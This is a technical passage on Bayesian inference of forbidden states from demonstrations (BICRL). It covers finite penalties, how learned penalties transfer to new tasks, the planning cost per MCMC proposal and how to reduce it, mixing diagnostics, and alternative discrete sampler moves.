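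A penalty handles the risk without a threshold. Glazier and colleagues subtract penalties from the nominal reward and set them to 50 in their experiments, where a straight step lowers the reward by 4. Each step beside a forbidden cell then has an expected penalty of 0.625, so an optimal agent would walk past up to six such cells rather than take one extra step to avoid them. They also argue that people treat many rules this way, for example when they break a speed limit in an emergency.

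BICRL's likelihood depends only on the actions the demonstrator chose, so a slip into a forbidden cell doesn't count against the true set as long as the data record the intended action. A deliberate violation does count against it, but other evidence can outweigh the violation. In the three-route example, suppose the demonstrator takes B twenty times and A once. Under absolute prohibitions, the one trip along A reduces A's marginal to zero, and under the model, the twenty trips along B are then repeated mistakes. With a finite penalty of w = −10, A's marginal is indistinguishable from 1.

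This tolerance disappears if the penalty is too harsh. With w = −100, the single trip along A would be so improbable if A were forbidden that the marginal probability of A being forbidden falls to 0.29. A side effect of finite penalties keeps it from falling to zero.

### When penalties cancel

With one trip along B and w = −10, the four sets that leave B free have almost the same likelihoods as under absolute prohibitions. The four sets that forbid B had zero likelihood before. Three of them now have likelihoods of at most 0.0003, but the set that forbids all three routes has a likelihood of 0.117, exactly the same as the empty set. These two match because forbidding all three routes lowers every route's return by 10, which multiplies every softmax weight by e⁻¹⁰, and that factor cancels when the weights are divided by their total.

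With a finite penalty, the marginals become 0.89 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.55 for C, compared with 0.89, 0 and 0.53 under absolute prohibitions. Almost all of B's 5% comes from the set that forbids everything. More trips along B soon remove this probability, because that set explains a preference for B no better than the empty set does.

The effect lasts longer when the demonstrator does what the nominal reward predicts. If the demonstrator takes A, the best route, the nominal reward explains the choice well, and so does forbidding everything. After one such trip, A still has a 19% chance of being forbidden, and after ten it has a 9% chance. Under absolute prohibitions, the first trip would have ruled out the possibility that A is forbidden.

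The extreme case is a cell that every route must cross, such as the only doorway between the start and the goal. If every route crosses the doorway once and there is no discounting, forbidding it adds the same penalty to every route, so the likelihood doesn't change. The doorway's marginal probability of being forbidden then stays at its prior value of 50%, however many times demonstrators walk through it.

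Discounting weakens this cancellation because it shrinks later penalties. With γ = 0.95 and w = −10, the discounted penalty for entering the doorway is 0.88 smaller on the fifth step than on the third. Forbidding the doorway therefore lowers the odds of choosing the quicker approach by a factor of 2.4, so a demonstrator who takes that approach provides some evidence that the doorway is allowed. Going through the doorway would be much better evidence if the demonstrator could refuse the task.

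With finite penalties, the softmax compares only differences between routes, so BICRL can assign an ordinary likelihood to a set of prohibitions that nobody could obey. A harsher penalty does not solve this problem. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which trains language models under constraints, lets penalties grow without bound and notes that if the constraint is infeasible, meaning no policy can comply, every policy's return goes to minus infinity in the limit. If the demonstrators are known to have had a permitted route, the sampler should discard any vector that prohibits every route. In the three-route example, this lowers B's marginal from 0.05 to 0.0002.

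### How large is the penalty?

BICRL also has to infer w, and the data provide almost no information about w over large ranges of its values. The table shows the three-route example after one trip along B. The last column averages the likelihood over the eight sets, so it measures how well each penalty explains the trip when the sets are equally probable beforehand.

| Penalty w | Marginal of A | Marginal of B | Marginal of C | Average likelihood |
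|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.117 |
| −1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.136 |
| −3 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.231 |
| −10 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.279 |
| −1000 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.279 |

At w = 0, entering a forbidden cell carries no penalty, so every set of forbidden cells has the same likelihood and the marginals stay at the prior of 50%. If the chain spends much of its time near w = 0, those samples pull every marginal towards 50%. This can happen when the demonstrations only weakly favour a penalty. Here, the harshest penalties are only 2.4 times as likely as no penalty.

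At large penalties, the likelihood levels off, because once a demonstrator almost never enters a forbidden cell, a harsher penalty makes no visible difference. This follows from the result of Massiani and colleagues, since an optimal demonstrator behaves the same under every large enough penalty.

If the prior treats all negative penalties as equally likely, the posterior cannot sum to one, however much data there is. When nothing is forbidden, the penalty never applies, so the empty set has the same positive likelihood for every w, and adding up that constant over an infinite range gives an infinite total. A chain with such a prior would drift towards ever harsher penalties without settling. The prior therefore needs a bounded range or a tail that shrinks fast enough.

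The choice of range largely determines the estimated penalty. If the prior on w is uniform between −100 and 0, the posterior mean after the trip along B is about −51. If the range is −1000 to 0, the mean is about −501. A planner that penalizes each cell by the average of its indicator times the penalty would penalize C by about 28 in the first case and 277 in the second, although the evidence about C is the same and C's marginal is close to 0.55 in both.

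Occasional violations make the penalty measurable. Suppose action A is forbidden but would otherwise be worth 2 more than the permitted action B. The softmax then gives the log-odds of taking A over B as β(2 + w), where w is the penalty and β is the demonstrator's assumed reliability. A demonstrator who takes A once and B twenty times has log-odds of about −3, so the penalty is about −5 if β = 1 and about −8 if β = 0.5. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on the accuracy of the assumed β. Demonstrators who never break the rules show only that the penalty is not small.

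### Moving to a new task

The exact penalty often doesn't matter in the original environment, but it can on a new task. Liu and colleagues give an example with two paths worth 10 and 9, where the better path crosses a forbidden state and the expert always takes the other. A penalty of −1.5 would explain this, since it lowers the better path to 8.5. If the second path is worth only 8 on a new task, an agent that uses the learned penalty compares 8.5 with 8 and takes the forbidden path. An agent that had learned a prohibition would still avoid it.

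BICRL is less exposed to this failure than the example suggests, because it doesn't settle for the smallest penalty that makes the expert's path optimal. With β = 1 and w = −1.5, a softmax demonstrator would take the second path only 62% of the time, so ten trips that all take it are about 115 times as likely under a very harsh penalty as under this one. But penalties around −4 still make the ten trips more than half as likely as the harshest penalties do, and they would be too small to deter an agent on a task where the forbidden path saved 5.

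Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed folding constraints into the reward and learning them with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach, which learns a correction to the reward of each state and action, with learning a separate cost function that the agent must keep within a budget. Its upper bound on the number of samples for reward corrections is (1 − γ)² times the bound for cost functions, ignoring other constants. At γ = 0.9, that is a hundredfold difference, although comparing upper bounds doesn't establish how many samples each method actually needs.

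Cost functions transfer to new tasks better than reward corrections do. Yue and colleagues proved that under absolute prohibitions, a correctly inferred cost function still keeps the agent out of the unsafe states and actions that the old and new environments share. They also derived conditions under which a reward correction fails to do so.

The paper's worked example is a grid of 2 by 5 cells with a goal worth 10, a discount factor of 0.7 and a forbidden cell on the direct path. At first, a correction of −3 is enough to keep the agent out of the forbidden cell. From the cell before it, going straight on is worth −3 + 0.7 × 7 = 1.9, and the detour is worth 2.4. If the goal's reward doubles to 20, going straight on is worth 6.8 and the detour 4.8, so the agent enters the forbidden cell. The correction stops working once the goal is worth more than about 12. In the full example, some moves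 also become random in the new environment.

They then tested both approaches in four gridworlds. In the original environments, the goal was worth 1 and the agent took a random action 5% of the time. In the new ones, the goal was worth 2, 7, 7 and 15, and the agent took a random action 10% of the time. Agents learned faster with reward corrections in the original environments but ended up with unsafe policies in the new ones, while the policies based on cost functions converged to zero cost and the expert's reward. The results support the theory, but a fixed penalty handles a larger reward at the goal worse than any other change, so the tests don't show how often penalties would fail under milder changes.

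The guarantee also depends on an absolute prohibition. Yue and colleagues note that with a budget above zero, any state can be part of an acceptable policy, so a cost function loses its guarantee as well. The cost function is still more robust to changes in the reward, because the agent must keep its violations within the budget however much it could gain by exceeding it.

The size of penalty that a new task needs depends on more than its rewards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) analyses an agent that stays in an unsafe state forever once it enters one, paying C at every step. Suppose that a bad action leads to such a state within H steps and that rewards lie between r_min and r_max. Even the worst safe future beats the best unsafe one if

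C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between −1 and 0 and γ = 0.95, the penalty C must exceed 1.7 if failure comes within 10 steps and 13 if it can take 50. A penalty learned where mistakes quickly lead to failure can therefore be too small where failure takes longer.

BICRL has an advantage over a plain reward correction because it stores the indicators separately from the penalty. On a new task, a planner can keep the indicators' marginal probabilities, discard the sampled penalty w, and either forbid every cell above some probability outright or choose a penalty large enough for that task. Glazier and colleagues learn only penalties, so they must convert them into probabilities before comparing constraints across environments with different reward scales.

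Reusing the marginals requires some care with cells that every demonstrator had to cross. The penalty on a doorway with a marginal of 50% made no difference on the original task, since every route incurred it. On a new task with a second way in, the same penalty might lead a planner to take a long detour around the doorway, even though every demonstrator had walked through it.

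## What does each proposal cost, and how can the cost be cut?

BICRL spends nearly all its computing time on planning solves. Each proposal needs a new solve because even a single flip can change the values of distant states. Suppose a grid has a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of −10, and a single doorway that every cell in the left half must use to reach the goal. Marking the doorway as forbidden lowers the value of the cell next to it by 10, and the value of a cell 20 steps further back by 10 × 0.95²⁰, or 3.6. If the grid also had a longer route around the doorway, only some cells would switch to it, and finding out which ones generally requires computing the values again.

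The sampler must compute the likelihood of each proposal before accepting or rejecting it, because the acceptance probability depends on that likelihood. In the three-route example, the sampler rejects 61% of proposals, so if each proposal needs its own planning solve, 61% of the solves are spent on rejected proposals.

### Operation counts

Value iteration, the simplest planning method, starts from a rough guess at the action values and repeatedly applies the equation for Q(s, a) to every state and action. With n states, A actions and k possible next states per action, each sweep through the states and actions takes about nAk multiplications. If the program stores the transitions as a full table, including zeros for impossible moves, each sweep takes n²A multiplications.

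Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. Reducing the error a millionfold takes 270 sweeps with γ = 0.95 and 1,375 with γ = 0.99. This accuracy is useful because small errors add up over the demonstrations. An error of e in the action values can change the log-probability of each recorded action by up to 2βe. If γ = 0.95, every step has a reward of −1 and all values start at zero, the initial error is roughly 20, and 270 sweeps reduce it to 0.00002. With 200 recorded actions and β = 1, the log-likelihood is then off by at most 0.008.

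Policy iteration starts by picking an action for every state. It then finds the exact values of that policy by solving n linear equations, one per state, switches to better actions wherever there are any, and repeats these two steps until nothing improves. It usually needs only a few rounds, but solving the equations by standard elimination takes about n³/3 multiplications per round.

The table compares these methods on two grids with eight directions of movement, where any move can slip into one of the other seven directions, so k = 8. It assumes γ = 0.95, five rounds of policy iteration, 100 proposals per cell and a computer that does a billion multiplications per second.

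| Planning method | One solve, 10 by 10 | One solve, 30 by 30 | Whole chain, 10 by 10 | Whole chain, 30 by 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, possible moves only | 1.7 million | 16 million | 17 seconds | 23 minutes |
| Value iteration, full table | 22 million | 1.7 billion | 3.6 minutes | 44 hours |
| Policy iteration, standard elimination | 1.7 million | 1.2 billion | 17 seconds | 30 hours |

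The larger grid has nine times as many cells, but the whole chain takes 81 times as long in the first row, 729 times as long in the second and about 6,400 times as long in the third. Policy iteration could take less time than shown, because a linear solver that skips the zeros is much faster on a grid. The estimates assume that 100 proposals per cell are enough on both grids, which may be optimistic for the larger one.

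### Is the growth cubic?

In *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023) criticised the greedy method of *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* because its running time grows cubically with the number of states, which rules out continuous environments. They said the same limitation applies to Bayesian methods such as BICRL.

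The cubic figure for the greedy method comes from an operation count in McPherson (2022), *Towards Mutual Understanding between Mortals and Machines in Motion for Safety*. The algorithm works backwards through time. At each time step it loops over every state, action and next state, and updates one number for each candidate constraint. With |C| candidates, that takes on the order of n²A|C| operations. If every state and every action is a candidate, then |C| = n + A and the count is n²A(n + A), which is cubic in n. The count leaves out the number of time steps, which multiplies the total and may have to grow on larger grids.

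With this much computation, the greedy method scores every possible single addition at once. BICRL scores one flip per solve, and each solve takes n²A operations per sweep with a full table, so proposing each of the n cells once takes about n³A operations per sweep. One round of flips through the grid therefore takes about as much computation as one greedy pass. However, in McPherson's gridworld test, the greedy method had found the true constraints by its fifth pass, whereas the chain in the table above goes through the grid 100 times.

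Cubic growth is therefore a fair description of BICRL with a full transition table, as long as the number of proposals per cell stays constant. The growth is cubic because the full table treats every cell as a possible next state. In a grid like McPherson's, a move can end in only a few cells, and storing only those makes the growth quadratic for both methods.

The point about continuous environments is stronger, because BICRL needs one indicator per state. Liu and colleagues also list it as a method for discrete states. A fine grid can approximate a continuous space, but the amount of computation rises quickly. Halving the cell width in a two-dimensional grid gives four times as many cells and, with quadratic growth, 16 times the computation. If the state also includes velocity in both directions, halving the width in all four dimensions gives 16 times as many cells and 256 times the computation.

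Baert and colleagues' method also requires planning. In each iteration, it learns a policy for the current cost function, then adjusts that function to bring the policy's behaviour closer to the demonstrations. It uses neural networks instead of tables, so it can handle continuous spaces, and it returns one cost function rather than a distribution.

### Reusing the previous solution

Successive guesses differ in one cell or in the penalty, which leaves much of the previous solution useful. The easiest way to reduce computation is to start value iteration from the previous action values instead of zero (a warm start). Value iteration converges to the same answer from any starting point, so the result is still exact up to the stopping tolerance. The number of sweeps saved depends on how much the values change. If flipping a cell changes some value by 10, the initial error falls only from about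 20 to 10, which saves 14 of the 270 sweeps. If the flip changes no value by more than 0.1, the warm start saves about 100 sweeps.

PolicyWalk, Ramachandran and Amir's sampler for rewards, reuses the policy instead. After each proposal, it computes the old policy's values under the new reward and checks whether another action is now better in any state. If not, the old policy is still optimal, and the likelihood can be computed from these exact values. Otherwise, the sampler runs policy iteration starting from the old policy, which also gives exact values.

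The first branch can be very cheap. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under the old policy π, and let M be the inverse of I − γP. The entry of M in row s and column j is the expected discounted number of visits to state j for someone who starts in state s and follows π. When BICRL marks state j as forbidden, the values of the old policy become

V_new = V + w · (m_j − e_j) / γ

where m_j is column j of M, and e_j is a vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. Subtracting e_j removes the visit at the start, since the penalty applies only on entering a state. Dividing by γ accounts for the penalty arriving on the step that enters it. For example, if the policy moves deterministically from s and enters j on the third step, the entry is 0.95³ and the value of s changes by −10 × 0.95², or −9.0. Unmarking the state reverses the sign.

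On the 10-by-10 grid, this update takes about 100 multiplications, and checking every action takes one sweep, or 6,400. A full solve takes 1.7 million. Marking a cell is particularly easy when the grid has no slips and no best action enters the cell. The column then contains only the visit at the start, so no state value changes and the old policy stays optimal. Only the action values of moves into the cell change.

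If the best action changes in some states, the program also has to correct the inverse. Each such state changes one row of P, and the standard formula for updating the inverse then takes about n² multiplications. On the 30-by-30 grid, that is 810,000 per state, so once a flip changes the best action in about 20 states, running value iteration from scratch is just as fast. Rounding errors also build up, so the program should recompute the inverse from time to time.

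Penalty steps can be sped up in the same way. For a fixed policy, a state's value is its value under the nominal reward plus the penalty w times the expected discounted number of times the policy enters a forbidden state. A program that stores the nominal value and the expected count separately can compute the values for a new penalty with one multiplication per state, then run the same check.

These shortcuts depend on a likelihood that uses optimal action values, as PolicyWalk's does. Soft action values, which Liu and colleagues use in their account of BICRL, average over all actions, so any change in the reward shifts the policy slightly. The old policy is then no longer exactly right, although warm starts still work.

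### Caching and stopping early

A program can also store the likelihood of every guess it scores and reuse it if the same guess comes up again. This is exact, but a stored likelihood is valid only for the penalty that produced it, which limits how often it can be reused. Suppose the chain on an 81-cell grid makes nine flip proposals between penalty steps, and every penalty step is accepted. On average, only 0.4 of the nine proposals would repeat a cell, so the cache would avoid at most about 5% of the solves. It helps more if the penalty can take only a few fixed values and the demonstrations have settled most cells. The chain then keeps proposing the same flips that it almost always rejects, and only the first attempt at each needs a solve.

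The program can also reject some flips without finishing value iteration. The Metropolis rule compares the likelihood ratio with a random number between 0 and 1, and the program can draw that number before it starts planning. During value iteration, the size of the latest change bounds the remaining error, and therefore the likelihood. The program can stop as soon as the upper bound on the likelihood is too low for acceptance.

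Suppose a flip would lower the log-likelihood by 20 and the random number drawn allows a fall of at most 1. With 200 recorded actions and β = 1, the sampler can reject the flip after 118 sweeps and reach the same decision as a full solve of 270. Accepted proposals still need all 270 sweeps because the next comparison uses their likelihood.

Other ways to reduce computation change the result. Michini and How (2012) sped up Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning by concentrating the computation on states near the demonstrations. For constraint inference, this would be risky where a shortcut runs far from the recorded path, because the demonstrator's not taking it can be the best evidence that something along it is forbidden. Some likelihoods need no planning, but they require a different kind of data or a different model of the demonstrator.

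### Sampling values instead of rewards

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* removes the planning solve from reward inference by reversing the order of the calculation. Computing values from rewards is expensive because the value of each state depends on the values of later states, which are also unknown. Computing rewards from values takes one step. If the reward depends only on the current state, then

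R(s) = V(s) − γ · max Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a. For example, a state worth −4.8 whose best neighbour is worth −4 must have a reward of −4.8 + 0.95 × 4, or −1. Doing this for every state takes about as much work as one sweep of value iteration.

The paper's sampler, ValueWalk, therefore treats the values as the unknowns. To score a candidate set of values, it does the following:

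1. It finds the best action in each state and computes the rewards that would produce these values.
2. It computes the prior probability of those rewards and multiplies it by the determinant of I − γP, which corrects for the way the conversion stretches some regions and compresses others.
3. It computes the softmax likelihood of the demonstrations directly from the values.

The determinant is slow to compute, but it changes only when the optimal policy does, so the program can reuse the stored value until then. Leaving the determinant out made no significant difference to the samples.

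The whole calculation is also easy to differentiate, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the current guess as a ball on a surface where more probable guesses lie lower. It gives the ball a random push, uses the slope to follow its path for many small steps, and proposes the point the ball reaches. A proposal can therefore change every value at once and still be plausible, whereas PolicyWalk changes one reward by a small amount.

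To measure how much each change contributes, the paper also tested PolicyWalk-HMC, which plans from rewards as PolicyWalk does but makes gradient-based moves. The smallest test was a 3-by-3 grid with a goal worth 10, an unsafe cell worth −30 and 50 recorded steps. PolicyWalk-HMC and ValueWalk each drew 1,000 samples after 100 warm-up steps. Plain PolicyWalk drew a million, because its successive samples are much more alike. The posteriors from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk did not differ significantly in any of the nine rewards. The paper then timed all three samplers on larger versions of the grid. The table gives the seconds per effective sample, which is the time each sampler takes to produce as much information as one independent draw.

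| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk-HMC | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, gradient-based moves make PolicyWalk about 13 times faster, and working with values, as ValueWalk does, is another 24 times faster. A thousand effective samples would take 68 hours with PolicyWalk without gradients and 13 minutes with ValueWalk. With nine states, gradients hardly help, and ValueWalk is only about four times as fast as PolicyWalk.

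PolicyWalk's time grows 27-fold when the number of states goes from 36 to 144, while ValueWalk's grows by only 8%. Fixed software overheads probably dominate ValueWalk's times at these sizes, so they are a poor basis for extrapolating to thousands of states. The PolicyWalk row is the closest available guide to BICRL, since both samplers make small random moves and need new action values after each one. It is only a rough guide, because a chain over real-valued rewards can need a very different number of moves per effective sample than one over indicators.

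Sampling can be slow even without planning. On three simulated control tasks with continuous states, ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours to train, while AVRIL, which fits an approximate distribution instead of sampling, took 1 to 5 minutes.

### Why ValueWalk does not work directly on indicators

ValueWalk can choose the values freely because its prior allows any reward in any state, but BICRL's prior restricts the rewards. Suppose the penalty applies in the forbidden state itself, so that the formula above still holds. With a nominal reward of −1 and a penalty of −10, each state's reward must be either −1 or −11. If the value of the state worth −4.8 changes to −4.5, its reward becomes −0.7, which isn't allowed, and the rewards of neighbouring states may change too. For a fixed penalty, only 2ⁿ isolated sets of values correspond to valid indicator vectors, and a continuous move has zero probability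 of landing on one of them.

Real-valued rewards can cause a milder mismatch. If the reward depends only on the state, there are n unknown rewards but nA action values, so most sets of action values correspond to no valid reward. ValueWalk avoids this by sampling the n state values instead, as in the formula above. BICRL has no equivalent fix, because n yes-or-no indicators and one penalty cannot match n real numbers.

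Letting each indicator take any value between 0 and 1 would make gradients available, but a state that is 30% forbidden has no meaning in the original model. A prior that pushes the indicators towards 0 and 1 would reduce this problem, but it would also create a region of low probability between them, which gradient-based moves rarely cross.

Gradients could still help choose which indicator to flip. PolicyWalk-HMC computes its gradient with the optimal policy held fixed, so the same matrix M as before gives the effect of each state's reward on the values. One gradient gives a rough estimate of how much each of the n flips would change the likelihood. A sampler could propose the promising flips more often without changing the posterior, as long as the acceptance rule accounted for the unequal proposal probabilities. It would still need to compute the exact likelihood for each proposal.

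### Samplers since ValueWalk

Later work on inferring rewards still uses both samplers. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies how to choose the most useful demonstration to request next, used ValueWalk where every state had its own random reward and PolicyWalk where the rewards had more structure. BICRL's rewards are also highly structured, which makes its planning solves similarly hard to avoid. The 2025 paper's experiments restarted the sampler after every new demonstration, with 100 warm-up steps followed by 200, 500 or 1,000 steps depending on the environment. A variational method, which fits an approximate distribution, gave uncertainty estimates too unreliable for choosing demonstrations.

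Bajgar and colleagues proposed a better variational method in 2026. It fits a Gaussian distribution over the optimal values and derives the rewards from them, so it also avoids repeated planning. They tested it on 100 random 8-by-8 grids, each with five demonstrations of up to five steps, and used 5,000 ValueWalk samples per grid as the reference. The method's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states, compared with 89% for ValueWalk. Policies based on its average reward scored 71, compared with 75 for ValueWalk, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100.

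A Gaussian would not be this accurate for forbidden states, because it has only one peak. If a cell's reward is equally likely to be −1 or −11, the Gaussian with the same mean would be centred on −6, a reward the cell cannot have.

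## Does the chain reach all the plausible sets, and how would one know?

Detailed balance keeps BICRL's chain on the posterior once it gets there, but a finite run may end before the chain has covered the posterior. Mixing is how quickly the chain stops depending on its starting point and covers the posterior. The grid's layout strongly affects mixing because it determines which flips change the likelihood.

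### Cells that make no difference

On this map, a demonstrator walks along the top row from S to G and can move in any of eight directions:

```
S . . . G
. . . . .
. . . . .
```

As long as the top two rows are open, marking a cell in the bottom row as forbidden doesn't change the probability of any recorded move, because an equally good route always avoids it. Under a flat prior, the chain accepts every flip in that row, and the marginals for its cells stay at 50%.

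This is the fastest that single flips can mix, but it is still slow. On an 81-cell grid, the chain flips each such indicator about once in 81 iterations, so 10,000 iterations give about 125 effective samples and a standard error of 0.045. Each flip also requires a planning solve. If the demonstrations contain no information about 60 of the 81 cells, about three quarters of the solves are for those cells. The user can propose them less often without biasing the result, as long as the proposal probabilities stay fixed.

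Some priors slow the chain further, such as one that makes every total number of forbidden cells equally likely. The total then moves up and down at random, one cell at a time, so covering the range from 0 to n, the number of cells in the grid, takes on the order of n² flips. On a 30-by-30 grid, n² is 810,000.

### A gap with several ways through

The next map has a short route through a gap of three cells and a long route around the bottom. The symbols > and v are one-way doors, and # is a wall.

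```
# # 1 # #
S > 2 . G
v # 3 # .
. # # # .
. . . . .
```

Every path through the gap takes 4 steps, and the detour takes 8. Each step has a reward of −1, the penalty is −10, β = 1 and there is no discounting. The demonstrator takes the detour three times.

The demonstrator would take the detour on only 1.8% of trips if any of the three cells is open, but on 99.8% if all three are forbidden. The three trips are therefore about 171,000 times as likely when the whole gap is closed, but closing only one or two cells doesn't improve the fit. A chain that flips one cell at a time has to close the first two by chance.

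The table shows the average number of proposed gap-cell flips this takes when all the gap cells start open. For the wider gaps, the ways through are equally short and the detour is still 4 steps longer.

| Cells in the gap | Flat prior | Each cell 5% likely to be forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 649 |
| 5 | 43 | 212,000 |
| 10 | 1,187 | about 600 billion |

Under the flat prior, the number of proposals needed to find the closed gap grows roughly as 2^k for a gap of k cells. On a 30-by-30 grid, only one proposal in 90 falls on a gap of ten cells, so finding the closed gap takes about 107,000 planning solves. That is more than the 100 proposals per cell used in the earlier estimates of computing time.

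The 5% prior is much worse because it makes the set less probable with every flip before the last one. With three cells, marking one makes the set 19 times less probable than the empty set, and marking two makes it 361 times less probable. Marking all three makes it about 25 times more probable. The chain has to move to a less probable set twice before it reaches the better one, and it usually turns back. More demonstrations make the closed gap more probable, but they don't help the chain find it.

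Soft action values guide the chain, because under them each closed cell makes the detour a little more likely. With ten cells, three trips and a flat prior, the chain closes the gap after about 67 flips instead of 1,187. This is a practical reason to use soft values, although they also define a different posterior.

### Checks that a careful user would run

The standard check is to run several chains from different starting points and compare them with the Gelman–Rubin statistic:

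R̂ = √((W + B) / W)

Here W is the variance within each chain, averaged over the chains, and B is the variance of the chains' means. The formula has a small correction for short chains. If the chains agree, R̂ is close to 1. If an indicator is 1 in a fraction p of a chain's samples, its variance within that chain is p(1 − p).

The within-chain variance W can be zero for an indicator, which rarely happens for a real-valued unknown. If some chains mark a cell in every sample and the others never mark it, R̂ is infinite, which is a clear warning. If no chain ever marks the cell, R̂ is zero divided by zero, and the cell may be free or all the chains may have missed the sets that contain it.

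When an indicator's marginal is near 50%, its effective sample size is usually close to the number of times it changed. A cell whose indicator changed four times in 10,000 iterations therefore provides about four independent samples, even if its average looks smooth.

Both checks can pass even when the answer is badly wrong. Suppose a 30-by-30 grid has a gap of 15 cells, and four trips along the detour make it 99.7% probable that the whole gap is closed. Under a flat prior, a chain needs about 2.1 million iterations on average to reach a set that closes the gap. If the user runs four chains of 90,000 iterations from random starts, there is about an 84% chance that all four miss it. In that case, each chain gives every gap cell a marginal probability of about 50%. The chains agree, R̂ is near 1, and the indicators change often.

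Choosing the chains' starting states deliberately would expose this failure. One chain should start with all the cells that the demonstrators never entered marked as forbidden. In the example, the gap is closed at the start of that chain and stays closed, because opening it would make the demonstrations millions of times less likely. If the other three chains give a gap cell a 50% marginal probability of being forbidden, its R̂ is about 1.15. The user should also compare the chains' log-likelihoods, their numbers of forbidden cells and how often each important route is closed, because chains can agree on how often each cell is forbidden but disagree on which cells are forbidden together.

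A more reliable test is to compare the chain's marginals with exact ones, computed by enumerating every set on a small problem. If only 12 cells are in doubt, there are 4,096 sets. On a 10-by-10 grid, scoring them all for one penalty takes about 7 seconds at the speed assumed earlier, and 20 penalties take a little over 2 minutes. The test map should include a wide gap, because a chain that passes on an open grid may fail on one with gaps.

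### What the published samplers report

Papadimitriou and Brown average PBICRL's results over five random seeds, each with a random start. They don't report R̂, effective sample sizes or a comparison with enumeration. Two of their tasks have only four features, so a program could check all 16 indicator vectors for any fixed set of penalties.

In one of their experiments, a simulated running task, the method had to locate a boundary at position 8. With 20 demonstrations in each of two groups, the mean squared error was 50.68, with a standard deviation of 98.68. With 50 per group, the error fell to 0.13. The standard deviation in the smaller sample is about twice the mean, as one would expect if four runs ended near the boundary and one ended about 15 units away. Either too few demonstrations or a stuck chain could cause this, and running several chains on the same demonstrations would help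 to distinguish the two.

Papadimitriou and colleagues emphasise that BICRL infers constraints more accurately than earlier methods and produces safer policies. This is good evidence that the output is useful, but not that the chain covers the posterior, because a chain that reaches one good set and never leaves it can also score well.

The best-documented checks come from reward inference. For the 3-by-3 grid described earlier, *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also reports R̂ of at most 1.01 for every reward. These rewards are real numbers with gradients, so the result is little evidence of how well single flips mix.

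### Moves to add to single flips

Research on discrete sampling has produced many other moves. The table lists how many planning solves each would need in BICRL, where n is the number of cells in doubt. Only single flips have been tried on forbidden states. The other moves are candidates that have been tested on the problems in the last column.

| Move | What it does | Solves per iteration | Tested on |
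|---|---|---|---|
| Single flip | Changes one indicator | 1 | Forbidden states, constraint features |
| Swap | Exchanges two entries | 1 | Permutations |
| Block flip | Changes a connected group | 1 | Ising models (grids of interacting two-valued cells) |
| Parallel tempering | Runs K chains on flatter versions of the posterior | K | Artificial multimodal distributions, neural networks |
| Exact informed proposal | Scores every flip before choosing one | about n | Permutations, Ising models, record linkage |
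| Gradient-informed proposal | Estimates the effect of every flip | about 1 | Ising models, neural networks |

### Swaps and blocks

Swaps help when a route is clearly closed but either of two cells could be closing it, like A1 and A2 in the earlier example. Suppose the two cells are adjacent and only A1 is marked. Under the 5% prior on an 81-cell grid, single flips have to mark A2 before unmarking A1, which takes about 3,200 iterations on average. A swap moves the mark in one step. If four cells are marked in total, swapping a random marked cell with a random unmarked one makes this move about once in 308 attempts, while swapping a marked cell with one of its eight neighbours makes it about once in 32. Swaps never change the number of forbidden cells, so the chain still needs flips.

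Block flips can close a whole gap at once. A 30-by-30 grid has 13,500 straight runs of 2 to 10 cells, so a sampler that flips a random run would propose closing one particular ten-cell gap about once in 13,500 block moves, if all ten cells are open. Under the 5% prior, most cells are open most of the time, so far fewer than 600 billion flips are needed. Eight trips along the detour would provide enough evidence for the chain to accept the move.

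Under a flat prior, block flips barely help because about half of the gap cells are already marked as forbidden, and flipping them all marks the other half instead. A better move would sometimes mark the whole run as forbidden and sometimes replace it with a random pattern. The acceptance rule would have to be adjusted for this, but each attempt would still take only one solve.

In *Informed proposals for local MCMC in discrete spaces*, Zanella (2017) notes that for Ising models, algorithms with global updates do much better than single-cell updates when the distribution has several separate peaks, but do poorly when the data strongly determine individual cells. A grid of forbidden states can contain both kinds of region, so a mixture of block moves and single flips is the sensible choice.

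*Multiple Jump MCMC* (2026) takes a more general approach, extending a process that adds or removes one item at a time so that a single iteration can cross the whole space of yes-or-no vectors. On Gaussian graphical models, which describe the dependencies between variables, it was up to 200 times as fast as the previous best method. Processes of this kind compute a rate for every possible flip, which would take about n solves here. Inside a gap, those rates are all equal until one cell is left, so larger jumps would not find the closed gap much more reliably.

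### Parallel tempering

Parallel tempering runs several copies of the chain at different temperatures. A copy at temperature T samples from the posterior raised to the power 1/T, so higher temperatures give flatter distributions. Now and then, two copies at neighbouring temperatures propose to exchange their current sets, x and y, with acceptance probability

min(1, (π(y) / π(x))^(1/T₁ − 1/T₂))

where x is the current set of the copy at T₁. Only the copy at T = 1 provides samples of the real posterior.

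Parallel tempering works well when two plausible sets are separated by improbable ones. If every path between them passes through a set a million times less probable, the ordinary chain steps onto that set about once in a million attempts. At T = 4, the chance is about one in 32, so the hot copy crosses easily, and the exchanges pass the new set down to the copy at T = 1.

Flattening the likelihood doesn't help with a wide gap under a flat prior, because the likelihood there is already flat except at a single set. Under the 5% prior, however, tempering the prior as well as the likelihood removes the penalty on the early flips. The hottest copy then closes a five-cell gap in about 43 flips instead of 212,000, although the set still has to move down through the other copies.

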